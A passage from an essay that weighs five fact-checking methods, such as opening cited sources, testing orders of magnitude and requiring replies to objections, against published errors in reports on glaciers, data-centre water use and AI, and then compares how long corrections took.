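| Require a reasoned reply to every challenge | Perhaps | Yes | Only after publication | Only after publication | Only after publication | 10 minutes per comment |

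Opening the source is only partly effective as a check on the 2035 claim, because the WWF report does contain the date and hardly anyone could obtain the Hasnain report behind it. For the ransomware claim, a reader would have had to open the paper itself and read beyond its summary.

Testing the order of magnitude is the easiest check and catches the largest errors, but it works only for quantities with a known limit. People need a minimum amount of drinking water, and there is a limit to how fast ice can melt. No comparable limit applies to the share of criminals who use AI. Many of the numbers in AI reports are percentages of this kind, so the check that works for glaciers often can't catch errors in them.

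Checking a text for contradictions is worthwhile because it requires no outside knowledge. A reader commenting on Masley's post noticed that Hao's chapter compared the water use of another Google data centre, in Uruguay, to that of 55,000 people. This was a hint of the error, since it would be odd for one site to need as much water as a large town and another to need as much as a thousand large towns.

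The right specialist catches nearly every unsupported claim in the table. Hao's collaborator asked people who knew about the dispute over the data centre, but she needed someone who knew how the water service recorded its figures. The materials study is the exception, since specialists who read a paper normally assume that the data exist. Acemoglu and Autor were eminent in the student's own field and close enough to the work that he thanked them, but they still took time to become suspicious.

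All five checks look better here than they would in practice. The table includes only errors that somebody had already caught, and it is easy to say which check would have stopped an error once it is known. Errors that no check would catch are still in print, but they can't be included because nobody has found them.

Time matters most for the first and last checks. The AI Safety Report has more than 1,400 references, and one person spending 15 minutes on each would need about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, to open them all. Starting with the sources for numbers in the summary would take a small fraction of that time. Answering the Asia chapter's roughly 1,550 comments at ten minutes each would have taken about 260 hours.

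Requiring replies to objections catches an error only if somebody objects. Among the AI cases here, only Hao's has a recorded doubt from before publication, and the doubt was her own. If her publisher had required her to resolve it, she would have had to do the division or leave the comparison out. Even a reasoned reply to Saltz might have left the 2035 date in place.

After publication, the speed of a correction depended on who had to make it. Malatsi withdrew South Africa's policy two days after Article One's letter, when News24 had already published its story. Hao took about a month to make a correction. Deloitte took five weeks, and its report then needed correcting again. MIT spent more than three months on a confidential review before it warned anyone. Under the IPCC's error protocol, resolving a dispute over a sentence can take eight months.
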